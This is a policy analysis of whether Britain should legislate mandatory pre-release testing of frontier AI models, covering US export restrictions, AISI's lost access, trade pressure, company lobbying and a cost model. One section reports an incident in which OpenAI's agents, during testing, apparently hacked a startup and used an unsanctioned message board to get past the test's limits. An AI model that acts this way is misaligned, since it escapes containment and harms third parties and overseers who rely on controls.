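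Starmer's government spent the weekend lobbying for an exemption, but Washington put the chances at zero, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release, according to the record in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026). This was reassuring about AISI but did not help British companies that had just lost access to the models.

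The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). SC Magazine UK reported that Fable 5 returned the next day with a check on users' nationality and that Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved organisations.

Britain had no frontier AI law and still lost access to the models under the ban, which is evidence against the idea that it keeps its access by not regulating. The EU had such a law, lost access at the same time, and was also lobbying for an exemption (Chandler, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies*). American officials were worried about a jailbreak and who might exploit it, so foreign AI laws probably had little to do with the decision.

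Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026) reports that MPs on the Commons science committee concluded that British scientists could lose important technologies "at a whim" and asked for an overall plan for technological sovereignty. A white paper described in University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) also treats sovereign control of AI as a complex problem. The government had already promised £1.6 billion, with £500 million for British AI firms and £1.1 billion for hardware. This may help British companies, but it is much less than the largest American developers spend and is unlikely to produce a rival to Mythos soon, so for at least the next few years Britain will depend on models that another government can withdraw.

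### The withholding of Mythos 5.1

The second interruption affected AISI itself. At the start of September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to American organisations only. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed AISI before a release. That week, AISI did test OpenAI's Astra, which OpenAI rated "critical" for its hacking ability. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported fears that American developers were becoming protectionist.

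A likelier explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) identifies Politico's sources as a senior administration official and one other person. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. The senior official told Politico that the US went first "because they're American companies", and that this policy applied to every new frontier model.

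The request reportedly applied to models the companies had launched on 22 September. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so AISI missed more than one specialist product.

It is less certain that the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) says that it did, and calls it an order. Stan says more cautiously that Anthropic "appears to have agreed". Anthropic announced that it was coordinating with the US government to expand access to domestic and international partners, which fits a government limit but does not show who first proposed one. The official's claim about every new model is also hard to check. AISI tested Astra in early September, so either American officials had already finished with it or the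 policy was less consistent than the official suggested.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position after behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). AISI later tested Gemini 4 Argon and a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which supports the Telegraph's account. The interruption lasted about six weeks.

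### What a British statute would have changed

Even if Parliament had passed a law in 2025 barring developers from selling untested frontier models in Britain, Anthropic would not have had to show Mythos 5.1 to AISI, because it was not offering the model to British customers.

The models of 22 September are a better case for a statute. If British customers could buy them on launch day, the same law would have made the companies choose between a later British launch and earlier access for AISI. It would also have given the companies a commercial reason to argue in Washington for AISI's access. Under the voluntary system, a developer loses no sales by withholding a model from AISI.

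Parliament could instead require any developer that does business in Britain to submit every frontier model, wherever it is sold. This would have covered Mythos 5.1, and a British court could have fined Anthropic for refusing. But the White House could then have replaced its request with an export directive like the one in June, and Anthropic could not have obeyed British law without breaking American law. Most companies in that position would pay the British fine. Smith reads the cyber bill amendment as giving Britain the power to test foreign AI companies, but that power would meet the same obstacle.

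A statute would therefore be fairly effective against a reluctant company but of little use against a determined American government. The September dispute fell between these cases. The White House made a request with no evident legal force and dropped it within weeks. A British legal duty might have made the companies less willing to go along with the request, though the administration might have responded with a stronger measure.

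### Reynolds's argument

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected an AI law on 6 December 2026, the day after the head of MI6 asked developers to submit models for testing. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the BBC Britain might take a legal step and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models". He thought a legal duty to submit to independent testing would be counter-productive. He said that much of the AI race was between the United States and China, and that having rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules.

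Parliament could pass such a law, but Reynolds presumably meant that one country could not make it work, which is a more reasonable claim. He was also answering two proposals, a law to slow AI development and a law to test models. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports his concern that restricting the pace of development would leave Britain without the technology it needs to manage the risks. This is a good argument against a British limit on how fast American laboratories develop AI, which they could ignore, but a weaker one against a test that applies only to what they sell in Britain.

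Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Britain also has some companies to regulate. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, although its parent company is American, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there.

Reynolds's warning concerns access for customers, but officials also worry about access for testers. Constantin cites a Guardian report that they fear AISI could lose its early access to American tools if Britain creates a new regulator. That access is valuable. AISI had recently found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours. A company annoyed by a new law would lose almost nothing if it stopped sharing models with AISI, but it would lose revenue if it withdrew products from British customers. If the law required testing before sale, the company could not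 stop sharing models without also giving up British sales. The officials' fear is therefore most realistic if Parliament creates a regulator but leaves model access voluntary.

### Products that companies delayed or withheld

Companies really do keep AI products out of places whose laws they dislike. These are some of the best-known cases.

| Product | Britain | EU | Reason for the EU delay |
|---|---|---|---|
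| ChatGPT | No interruption | Unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in April 2023 | An order from Italy's privacy regulator |
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Questions from Ireland's privacy regulator |
| Meta's vision models, Llama 3.2 | September 2024 | Licence excluded users based in the EU | Meta blamed unpredictable regulation |
| Meta AI assistant | October 2024 | March 2025 | A dispute over training on users' posts |
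| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | December 2024 | About April 2025 | Apple blamed competition rules for large platforms |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | February 2025, after a US launch in December | February 2025 | OpenAI gave no detailed reason |

The release dates partly support Reynolds. Britain got Bard, Meta AI and Apple Intelligence four or five months before the EU, so British customers got some benefit from staying outside the EU's rules. Staying outside does not always help, since Britain waited as long as the EU did for Sora.

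But none of these delays came from a compulsory safety test. The causes given were privacy law, competition law and general complaints about regulation. Companies often need to redesign a product to comply with such laws, whereas a test before release mainly takes time. The EU's duties on frontier developers did not keep the main models out of Europe either. OpenAI launched GPT-5 there on 7 August 2025, five days after those duties began, although the Commission could not yet enforce them.

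The Centre for the Governance of AI puts the share of releases delayed or withheld at 7% in Britain and 11% in the EU. If a testing law raised Britain's rate to the EU's, roughly four more releases in every hundred would arrive late or not at all. That would do harm, particularly if one of the four were the best model for defending hospitals from hackers, but far less than losing access to frontier models altogether.

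### Britain's value as a market

The EU has about 450 million people and Britain about 69 million, so a developer might abandon Britain over a rule that it would accept from the EU. Italy's economy is smaller than Britain's, but OpenAI did not abandon it when the Italian regulator acted against ChatGPT in 2023. The company blocked Italian users, then added privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data, and returned within a month. However, the changes cost little, Italy was enforcing EU law, and OpenAI may have expected other European regulators to follow.

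Canada fared worse when it passed a law in 2023 to make large platforms pay for news. Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram there for more than two years. Google had threatened to do the same but agreed to pay C$100 million a year. Meta could give up Canadian news without losing many Canadian users, and it did not want other countries to copy the law. An AI company might similarly give up British sales to discourage other countries from copying a British law.

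It would give up more than Meta, however, because the model is the product it sells. Britain is also an unusually valuable market for its size. OpenAI said in July 2025 that Britain was one of its top three markets for paid subscribers and for developers who build on its models.

An imaginary developer with annual revenue of $60 billion, 4% of it from Britain, would lose $2.4 billion a year by leaving the British market. Delaying a new model there by two weeks would cost it at most about $92 million (2.4 billion ÷ 26), and probably much less, because most customers would keep paying for the old model. On those numbers, the company would object to the delay but accept it.

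A developer might reasonably leave Britain, however, if the law demanded something more valuable than two weeks, such as sending its model weights to a government computer that foreign spies could attack. Apple made a similar choice in February 2025, when it stopped offering its strongest encryption to new British users after the British government secretly demanded access to encrypted cloud data. It continued to sell iPhones in Britain. Parliament could avoid a similar dispute by letting AISI work on the developer's own computers.

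### Pressure through trade and diplomacy

American officials objected that Britain's demand to Apple could expose Americans' data, and in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. British newspapers later reported a new order limited to British users. This is the clearest case of the United States getting Britain to back down on a technology rule, and the demand had effects well beyond Britain.

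The Paris summit of February 2025 is weaker evidence, although people cite it more often. About 60 countries and international bodies, including China, India and the EU, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused, but their objections were almost opposite. Vance had attacked excessive regulation, whereas the British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security. The declaration was vague enough that Britain's complaint could have been sincere, and signing it would not have obliged anyone to test a model. Ministers may well have been glad to side with the Americans, but refusing to sign did not prevent them from introducing a bill.

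Three days after the summit, Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The new name suited the American administration, which distrusted the word "safety", but Britain was not copying the Americans, who renamed their own institute almost four months later. RUSI places both changes in a wider shift from safety towards security. The British institute continued to study loss of control under its new name.

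The trade pressure was more concrete. In February 2025 Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs against countries that taxed or fined American technology companies unfairly, and named Britain among those with a digital services tax. Britain still kept the tax when it reached a trade deal with the United States that May. It also kept enforcing the Online Safety Act against American websites, and in October Ofcom fined the forum 4chan £20,000. Britain can evidently defend an existing law against American objections, but a new law is easier to stop because ministers can avoid the argument by not introducing it.

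In September 2025, during Trump's state visit, the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a legally non-binding agreement on AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. In it they support "pro-innovation" AI policy, a phrase a minister could quote against almost any regulation, but they also promise cooperation between AISI and CAISI. American companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside the deal, £22 billion of it from Microsoft.

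The United States suspended work on the deal three months later. Newspapers reported American frustration over the digital services tax and British food standards. Britain had no frontier AI law at the time, so holding back on one had not protected the deal. But the suspension showed that Washington was willing to use technology cooperation as leverage in unrelated disputes. A minister planning an AI bill could reasonably expect the United States to object to it, but could not reasonably expect dropping the bill to resolve the other disputes.

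### Byrne's shared regime

Byrne would make up for Britain's small market by building a testing regime with Europe, India, Canada and Japan. Together with Britain, they have about two billion people and roughly 30% of the world economy, a market no leading developer could abandon to avoid a few weeks of testing.

The partners could also share the work. A developer might submit a model once and have the other members accept the results, rather than go through five sets of tests. AISI has experienced testers, while the European Commission has legal powers of access but too few staff, so the two would be considerably stronger together. Several of these governments already cooperate through an international network of AI safety institutes, which has run joint testing exercises.

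Few of the proposed members want binding rules. The EU has them, but Canada's bill lapsed and its AI minister has promised a lighter approach. Japan passed an AI law in May 2025 that relies on companies' cooperation and sets no penalties, and India's guidelines of November 2025 state that a separate AI law is not yet needed. Getting all five to adopt compulsory testing could take years. A start by Britain and the EU alone is more plausible, but a Labour government would have to defend following EU rules.

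A large market would not prevent the US government from intervening either. The June export ban applied to the EU and all four of Byrne's other countries. Washington might also be less willing to let AISI see a secret model if Britain had promised to share its findings with four partners. The group would need to agree which results testers could keep within one government. For instance, testers might give every member the overall verdict but share detailed instructions for an attack with only one government.

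### The Manchester Compact

The government prefers a wider agreement. Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) gives its four guardrails, which in plain terms are:

1. People can control AI, notice when it is going wrong and intervene.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
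3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Unlike Byrne's group, the G20 includes both the United States and China, where companies build nearly all the frontier models. But it works by consensus and cannot bind its members. The third guardrail comes closest to mandatory testing, but it does not require the check to happen before release or a government to carry it out, and it attaches no consequence to a bad result. Trump could probably accept it without changing American policy, because the accord he signed with six companies in September already provides for an outside auditor or evaluator. An agreement that wins American support this way would do little for AISI.

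Even that support is doubtful, because the White House has reportedly urged G20 members to take a "hands off" approach to new global rules, according to Ahmed. Burnham told the United Nations in September that Britain could be an honest broker between competing national interests. That role gives ministers another reason to avoid a quarrel with Washington over a domestic law. But if Britain had working rules at home, it could show the other members how they operate, including how long tests take and whether companies leave.

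The timetable is also long, because Burnham's summit in Manchester is not until November 2027. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, suggests that this timetable could change greatly. In the meantime, Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries. This could win support for common standards fairly quickly, because many governments have no testers of their own.

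Britain can pursue both the Compact and a law. Business Quarter reports that Burnham's plan keeps the option to introduce protections before the international negotiations end. Reynolds's claim that no country could act alone is hard to reconcile with that option, at least for testing. The government could at least draft a bill while it negotiates.

### America's own reviews

When ministers reportedly postponed the British bill in February 2025 to align with Trump, his administration had just revoked Biden's reporting duty and was attacking regulation abroad. By the autumn of 2026, the administration was itself reviewing models before release. Its task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, which The Straits Times treats as a sign that Trump's opposition to binding safety requirements may be shifting. A British duty to report incidents would now largely match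 what the American government requires of its own companies, so it is probably the easiest part of a testing law to defend in Washington.

Compulsory testing would still be harder to defend. The order of 2 June explicitly rules out licensing, and Trump also opposes robust regulation by other countries. But the administration has arranged official testing before release for its own benefit, so it can no longer easily argue that such testing is unnecessary or bound to hold back innovation. This removes much of the case for delaying legislation to align with American policy, though Reynolds's worry about access remains.

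The American reviews make a British law more useful in one way. Under the June order, the US government can have a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners see it. If AISI has to wait the full 30 days and the developer launches the next day, AISI will have almost no time to test, even though nobody has formally excluded it. Britain may learn something from the American results, because its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, works closely with the NSA. But the review deals mainly with hacking, so AISI would still need to test for biological risks and loss of control.

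A British statute could accommodate the American review by guaranteeing AISI a minimum period, perhaps 14 days, with a model before it goes on sale in Britain. A developer that shared the model with both governments at once could launch in both countries on the same day. If the American government insisted on going first and used its full 30 days, the developer could launch in the United States on day 30 and in Britain on day 44. That two-week delay would be much shorter than the EU's wait for Bard or Apple Intelligence.

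## Why governments wait and what waiting costs

American policy explains part of Britain's delay, but governments are also slow to regulate technologies that no superpower controls. Research on regulation and political economy offers several reasons, and the remedy depends on which of them applies. A government that lacks knowledge needs research, while one that fears losing investment needs other countries to adopt the same rules.

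### Explanations for delay

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that a government can easily change a technology's direction while the technology is new, but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. Sunak's case against early legislation in 2023 rested on the first part of the dilemma, that governments do not yet know what harm a new technology will do.

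Uncertainty is probably not the main reason for Britain's delay. If it were, ministers would say what they needed to find out and move towards a law as the answers came in. Britain has paid for research through AISI, but ministers have not named a finding that would make them legislate. The subject is not new to them either. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces British worries about catastrophic risks from AI back to around 2012.

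Governments may also wait because they compete for investment. If companies can easily move, each country has a reason to keep its rules a little looser than its neighbours'. Jirotka and Grieman (2025), two Oxford researchers, attribute the British government's hesitancy to "the fear of hobbling a potential cash cow". But competition does not always loosen rules. The political scientist David Vogel showed in *Trading Up* (1995) that a large market with strict rules, such as California, can raise standards elsewhere, because companies prefer to make one product for everyone.

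A government with that fear would avoid most rules that investors dislike, and Britain's record is mixed. The law firm TLT (2026) reports that Narayan's early priorities were chip manufacturing and AI-powered drones, and that the government had committed £150 million in advance to buying chips from British companies. But Narayan had hinted at a law to prevent the sale of significant AI companies abroad. Such a law would affect investors more directly than tests on a few American models, since it could lower the price they get for a company.

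Lobbying could also cause delay. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large one whose members each have a little. A testing law fits this pattern, because perhaps ten companies would pay for it and the whole public would benefit. If company opposition were the main obstacle, the bill should have revived when companies stopped opposing it. But OpenAI and Anthropic both called for regulation in the autumn of 2026, and Reynolds still rejected a testing law in December. This is decent evidence that something else was holding the bill back, unless the companies were saying something different in private.

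Parliamentary time is scarce, but ministers decide how to use most of it. In 2026 they found time for the cyber bill and a late amendment about AI, but not for the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented on 8 September. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that the government thought a ban was the wrong approach but was exploring narrower measures against national security risks. A shortage of expertise is a more plausible reason for the delay than a shortage of time. Few officials understand both frontier models and legislation, and Burnham had just abolished the department where many of them worked. This shortage would produce promises without detailed proposals, which is roughly what Britain has had since 2024.

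Finally, a government may hope that another will act first. A safer model benefits every country that uses it, so each would prefer another to bear the cost of regulating it. Reynolds told the BBC that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). But a government that was only waiting for an international agreement would probably prepare the domestic law needed to carry it out, and Britain has not published a draft.

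Several of these causes can operate at once, and the same ministerial speech may fit all of them. Dated drafts, advice to ministers and full records of meetings with companies would make it much easier to distinguish between them, but such papers are not normally released for about 20 years. On the public evidence, worry about access and investment, combined with the lack of a worked-out proposal, explains the delay better than pure uncertainty or a crowded timetable.

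### The case for waiting

The case for waiting is strongest when a government uses the time to test models under voluntary agreements and learn what goes wrong, then legislates when it knows more. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that if a decision is hard to reverse and better information is coming, keeping the choice open has value in itself. They were writing about building on wild land, but a statute can also be hard to reverse once companies have spent money on complying with it. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled road vehicles to 4 miles an hour, and 2 in towns, and Parliament did not substantially raise the limits until 1896.

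AI is a good example of what a government can learn by waiting. The bill Kyle described in 2024 would have made existing testing agreements binding, and those agreements mainly covered models approaching release. But in 2026, some of the worst incidents involved models still inside their developers' test environments. A law passed in 2024 might have committed AISI's limited staff to checking product launches just as the danger was appearing earlier in development.

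Britain has also waited successfully before. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in 1978. A committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock reported on embryo research in 1984, a voluntary licensing body started work the next year, and Parliament passed a statute in 1990. The statute adopted Warnock's 14-day limit on growing embryos for research, and the limit lasted more than three decades. Frontier Economics' *The UK's AI regulation opportunity* recommends similar patience with AI. The consultancy points out that the EU has been cutting back and postponing its own rules, although the EU did not postpone the duties on frontier developers.

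Voluntary testing also makes waiting less harmful. If AISI already finds most of the problems that a compulsory test would find, a law would prevent only the remaining harm.

### The replies

That last argument depends on access that a developer or the White House can withdraw, as AISI discovered in September 2026. A government that waits in order to learn needs to secure that access, which it could do with a short statute covering nothing else.

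Arrow and Fisher's reasoning also supports early action when the harm is irreversible. Parliament can repeal a bad testing law, even if it takes years and wastes money, but nobody can undo the release of an open-weight model or the deaths from an epidemic. Whether keeping options open means waiting or acting early depends on which mistake is harder to undo, and releasing one of the most dangerous open-weight models is harder to undo than passing a bad law.

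Legislators can also make a statute easier to correct by giving it an expiry date. The Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act, which made phone and internet companies keep records of communications, went through Parliament in under a week in July 2014. It was due to expire at the end of 2016, so ministers had to propose a replacement, and Parliament passed one in time. An expiry date limits how long a mistake lasts but does not prevent it, and the High Court found part of the Act unlawful within a year. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants AI regulation to become more flexible so that it can keep up with the technology.

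Delay can also make a later law harder to pass, which is the second half of Collingridge's dilemma. Westminster Brief records a speech by an MP who worked for the communications regulator Ofcom when Britain chose not to regulate the internet. The MP said the aim had been to support innovation, but large consolidated companies had mostly taken over the internet, and it was less diverse and less safe than people might want.

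The business committee also makes an economic argument, citing OECD estimates that AI could raise the growth of British labour productivity by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year, worth up to £38 billion in additional annual output. The MPs argue that Britain will not get the full benefit unless people trust AI, and that recent incidents have damaged this trust. The claim is plausible for hospitals and banks, which are accountable for the tools they use, but weaker for ordinary consumers, who often use technology they say they distrust.

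### A calculation with invented numbers

A simple model shows where the two sides disagree. A government can pass a testing law now or in T years. Each year without the law, there is a chance h of a harm that the law would have prevented, and that harm causes a loss of L. A badly designed law causes a loss of K. The chance that the law is badly designed is q₀ if the government passes it now and q₁ if it passes it later, when it knows more.

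Acting now has an expected cost of q₀K. Waiting has an expected cost of hLT + q₁K. Acting now is therefore better if

hLT > (q₀ − q₁)K

Suppose, purely for illustration, that L is £10 billion, T is 2 years, q₀ is 0.5, q₁ is 0.3 and K is £1.5 billion. The right-hand side is 0.2 × £1.5 billion, or £300 million, so the two choices cost the same when h is 1.5%.

| Assumptions | Expected harm during the delay | Saving from a better law | Cheaper choice |
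|---|---|---|---|
| h = 1% | £200m | £300m | Wait |
| h = 2% | £400m | £300m | Act now |
| h = 1%, and easy revision halves K | £200m | £150m | Act now |
| h = 1%, and the government learns nothing (q₁ = 0.5) | £200m | £0 | Act now |
| h = 2%, and it learns faster (q₁ = 0.2) | £400m | £450m | Wait |

The first two cases depend on whether h is 1% or 2% a year, and nobody can estimate the chance of a serious AI accident that precisely. The value of h is also smaller than that chance, because it includes only accidents that the law would prevent. If a testing law would prevent one serious accident in four, an h of 2% means an 8% chance of a serious accident each year.

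If h is 1% in the model, waiting another year costs £100 million, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a bad law by at least 6.7 percentage points (100 ÷ 1,500). A government can achieve that by running trials, publishing a draft and asking developers what is wrong with it, but is unlikely to do so by leaving the subject alone.

The model makes several simplifications that could reverse its result. It assumes that even a badly designed law prevents the harm. If such a law prevented nothing, acting now at an h of 2% would avoid only half of the £400 million, and waiting would be the better choice. The model also omits the ordinary cost of complying with a good law, which companies would start paying two years earlier, and it treats h as constant although AI models are improving quickly.

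Reynolds's fear of losing access to frontier models is also missing. Including it would add a large drawback to legislating, but if the risk of losing access will be the same in two years, most of that drawback applies to a later law too. His argument is therefore mainly a reason never to legislate alone. It supports waiting only if something will reduce that risk in the meantime, such as an international agreement or an American testing law.

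The table's largest omission is probably the risk of catastrophe. A 0.1% yearly chance of a disaster costing £1 trillion has an expected cost of £1 billion a year, which is more than everything in the table. Delay is very hard to justify for someone who believes the risk is that large and that a British law would prevent it, but someone who doubts either point may reasonably prefer to wait, given the same test results. A total in pounds also doesn't show who suffers the loss, and a government might accept a higher total cost to avoid a small chance of mass deaths.

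### What the Hugging Face incident changed

Events can speed up legislation when arguments do not. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that a law becomes possible when people recognise a problem, a workable proposal exists and the politics are favourable. He called this a policy window and thought it usually closed quickly. In the autumn of 1937, a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans. Congress had been arguing about a drug safety bill since 1933, and passed a version in June 1938. The law required companies, for the first time, to give the government evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

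OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack on 21 July 2026 and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to Fatimah (2026) in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. In a letter to Narayan published by the House of Commons, Onwurah wrote that OpenAI's agents had used an unsanctioned message board to get past the limits of the test.

Politicians responded within weeks. MLex's *AI CEOs should testify before Congress about security risks, House Democrats say* (2026) reports that by 10 August, 19 Democrats had asked the Speaker of the US House of Representatives to have the heads of the largest AI companies testify. They wanted to know what kinds of regulation would stop such incidents happening again. In Britain, the business committee invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to a hearing on 13 October. It published its questions in advance in *Meta, Google, OpenAI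 and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), including whether testing before release should be a legal duty and what would prevent a race to the bottom in safety.

Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic opened the hearing by explaining why they had left over safety concerns. The committee then put their evidence to representatives of the four companies. It announced a long-term inquiry the next day, in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), and published its ten gaps five weeks later.

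The incident was one of several causes of this activity. Breese also mentions the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of acting irresponsibly, and the reports of agents attacking government websites. Britain also had a new prime minister. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) had argued in July that he would have to balance domestic priorities against a more difficult geopolitical environment.

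The legislative result fits Kingdon's theory fairly well. The cyber bill was already in Parliament, so the government could add an amendment on AI incidents within three months of OpenAI's disclosure. It had no testing bill to amend. If ministers had published a draft testing bill in 2025, they or their critics could have used the same pressure to pass it.

A test required only before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which happened while OpenAI was evaluating its models. The incident is a more direct argument for rules on containment and reporting than for mandatory testing. A law written quickly after an accident can easily enact whatever people were already proposing, whether or not it would have prevented the accident.

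### Public opinion

British voters supported safety rules well before the incidents of 2026. In a survey that the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in March 2025, 72% of people said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% about two years earlier. In the same survey, 88% thought it important that the government or regulators be able to stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm. A YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI, published in February 2025, found 87% support for requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release.

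Ministers reportedly postponed the testing bill in the same month as the ControlAI poll, so popularity alone was not enough to prevent a delay. The poll question also mentioned a benefit but no drawbacks. Support might be lower if the question mentioned that Britain could get new models later than other countries, or that nobody yet knows how to prove a model safe. People who favour a law may also care much more about rents or hospital waiting times when they vote.

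These surveys came too early to show whether the Hugging Face incident changed anyone's mind. To measure that, pollsters would need to ask the same questions before and after it, and also ask people how AI ranks among their other concerns. A rise in that ranking would probably affect ministers more than a rise of a few percentage points in support for testing.

### What the companies want

OpenAI's position has changed more than once. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models. The next month, Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act. In August 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, a California bill stricter than the one that later became law. Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) reported that by March 2025 leading AI companies had gone from "begging for regulation"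 to talking about growth and beating China. In Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (May 2026), Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, was still asking for light regulation. He also worried that bad politics could crush AI companies if they did not share the wealth they created.

On 9 September 2026, Lehane called for mandatory rules. In *The AI policy window is open* (2026), he wrote that no first step would be perfect, but "the greater risk now is waiting too long to take one". He wanted common testing requirements, independent assessments and incident reports, and asked Congress to act before it adjourned. Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) is right about the contrast with 2025, but OpenAI had already moved part of the way. The policy agenda it published before the incident supported the frontier laws in California, New York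 and Illinois.

Lehane addressed his request to the United States, though he also called for compatible international standards. At the hearing on 13 October, representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic urged British MPs to regulate AI, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI та Anthropic закликали британських законодавців регулювати ШІ* (2026), which summarises a Wired report. A general call to regulate commits a company to much less than support for a particular bill does.

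A company can sincerely want safety rules and also profit from them. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described an alliance between groups with these two motives, using the example of American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they shut down legal competitors for the day. At an AI company, the same people may have both motives. A binding rule would let OpenAI delay a dangerous model without losing customers to a less careful rival, which would be good for both safety and OpenAI's business.

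Lehane's proposal does not look like a simple plan to keep competitors out. He would apply the federal rules to a handful of well-funded laboratories, including his own, and exempt startups. He also opposed using safety law to impose general restrictions on open-weight models, although free models compete with OpenAI's paid ones. But he endorsed four Californian bills that would cost OpenAI relatively little. One sets up a process for approving organisations that assess AI risks, another regulates AI auditors, and a third makes suppliers of synthetic DNA follow screening standards. Only the fourth, on children's use of companion chatbots, puts its main duties on companies that offer AI products.

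Political spending also indicates what people in the industry want. Leading the Future, a political group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, supports candidates who favour lighter AI rules. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stronger safeguards. The donation is better evidence of commitment than a blog post, but it does not rule out self-interest, since a company known for caution may gain when the law makes its rivals more careful.

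Lobbying can shape a law as well as delay it. The House of Lords committee that recommended mandatory tests in 2024 warned, as SCL reports, of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which companies come to control the rules meant to restrain them. Its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), observed that developers of open and closed models were each seeking rules that suited them. In September 2026, Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford, formerly the prime minister's AI adviser, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. She called this a clear conflict of interest. His new role is not evidence that he helped to delay a testing law, and Anthropic might well have wanted him to argue for one.

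Lehane wrote that OpenAI expected to support federal legislation that materially raised the safety bar, but he did not endorse any of the federal bills by name. The company would show its motives most clearly by supporting a law that let officials stop its releases and use testers it could not choose, because that would be a real commercial risk.

The companies' requests for regulation also weaken Reynolds's warning that Britain could lose access to their models if it passed a law, though the companies may have wanted a much lighter law. Before deciding, ministers could ask OpenAI and Anthropic to state in writing whether they would keep selling new models in Britain if AISI had a legal right to test each one for 14 days first.
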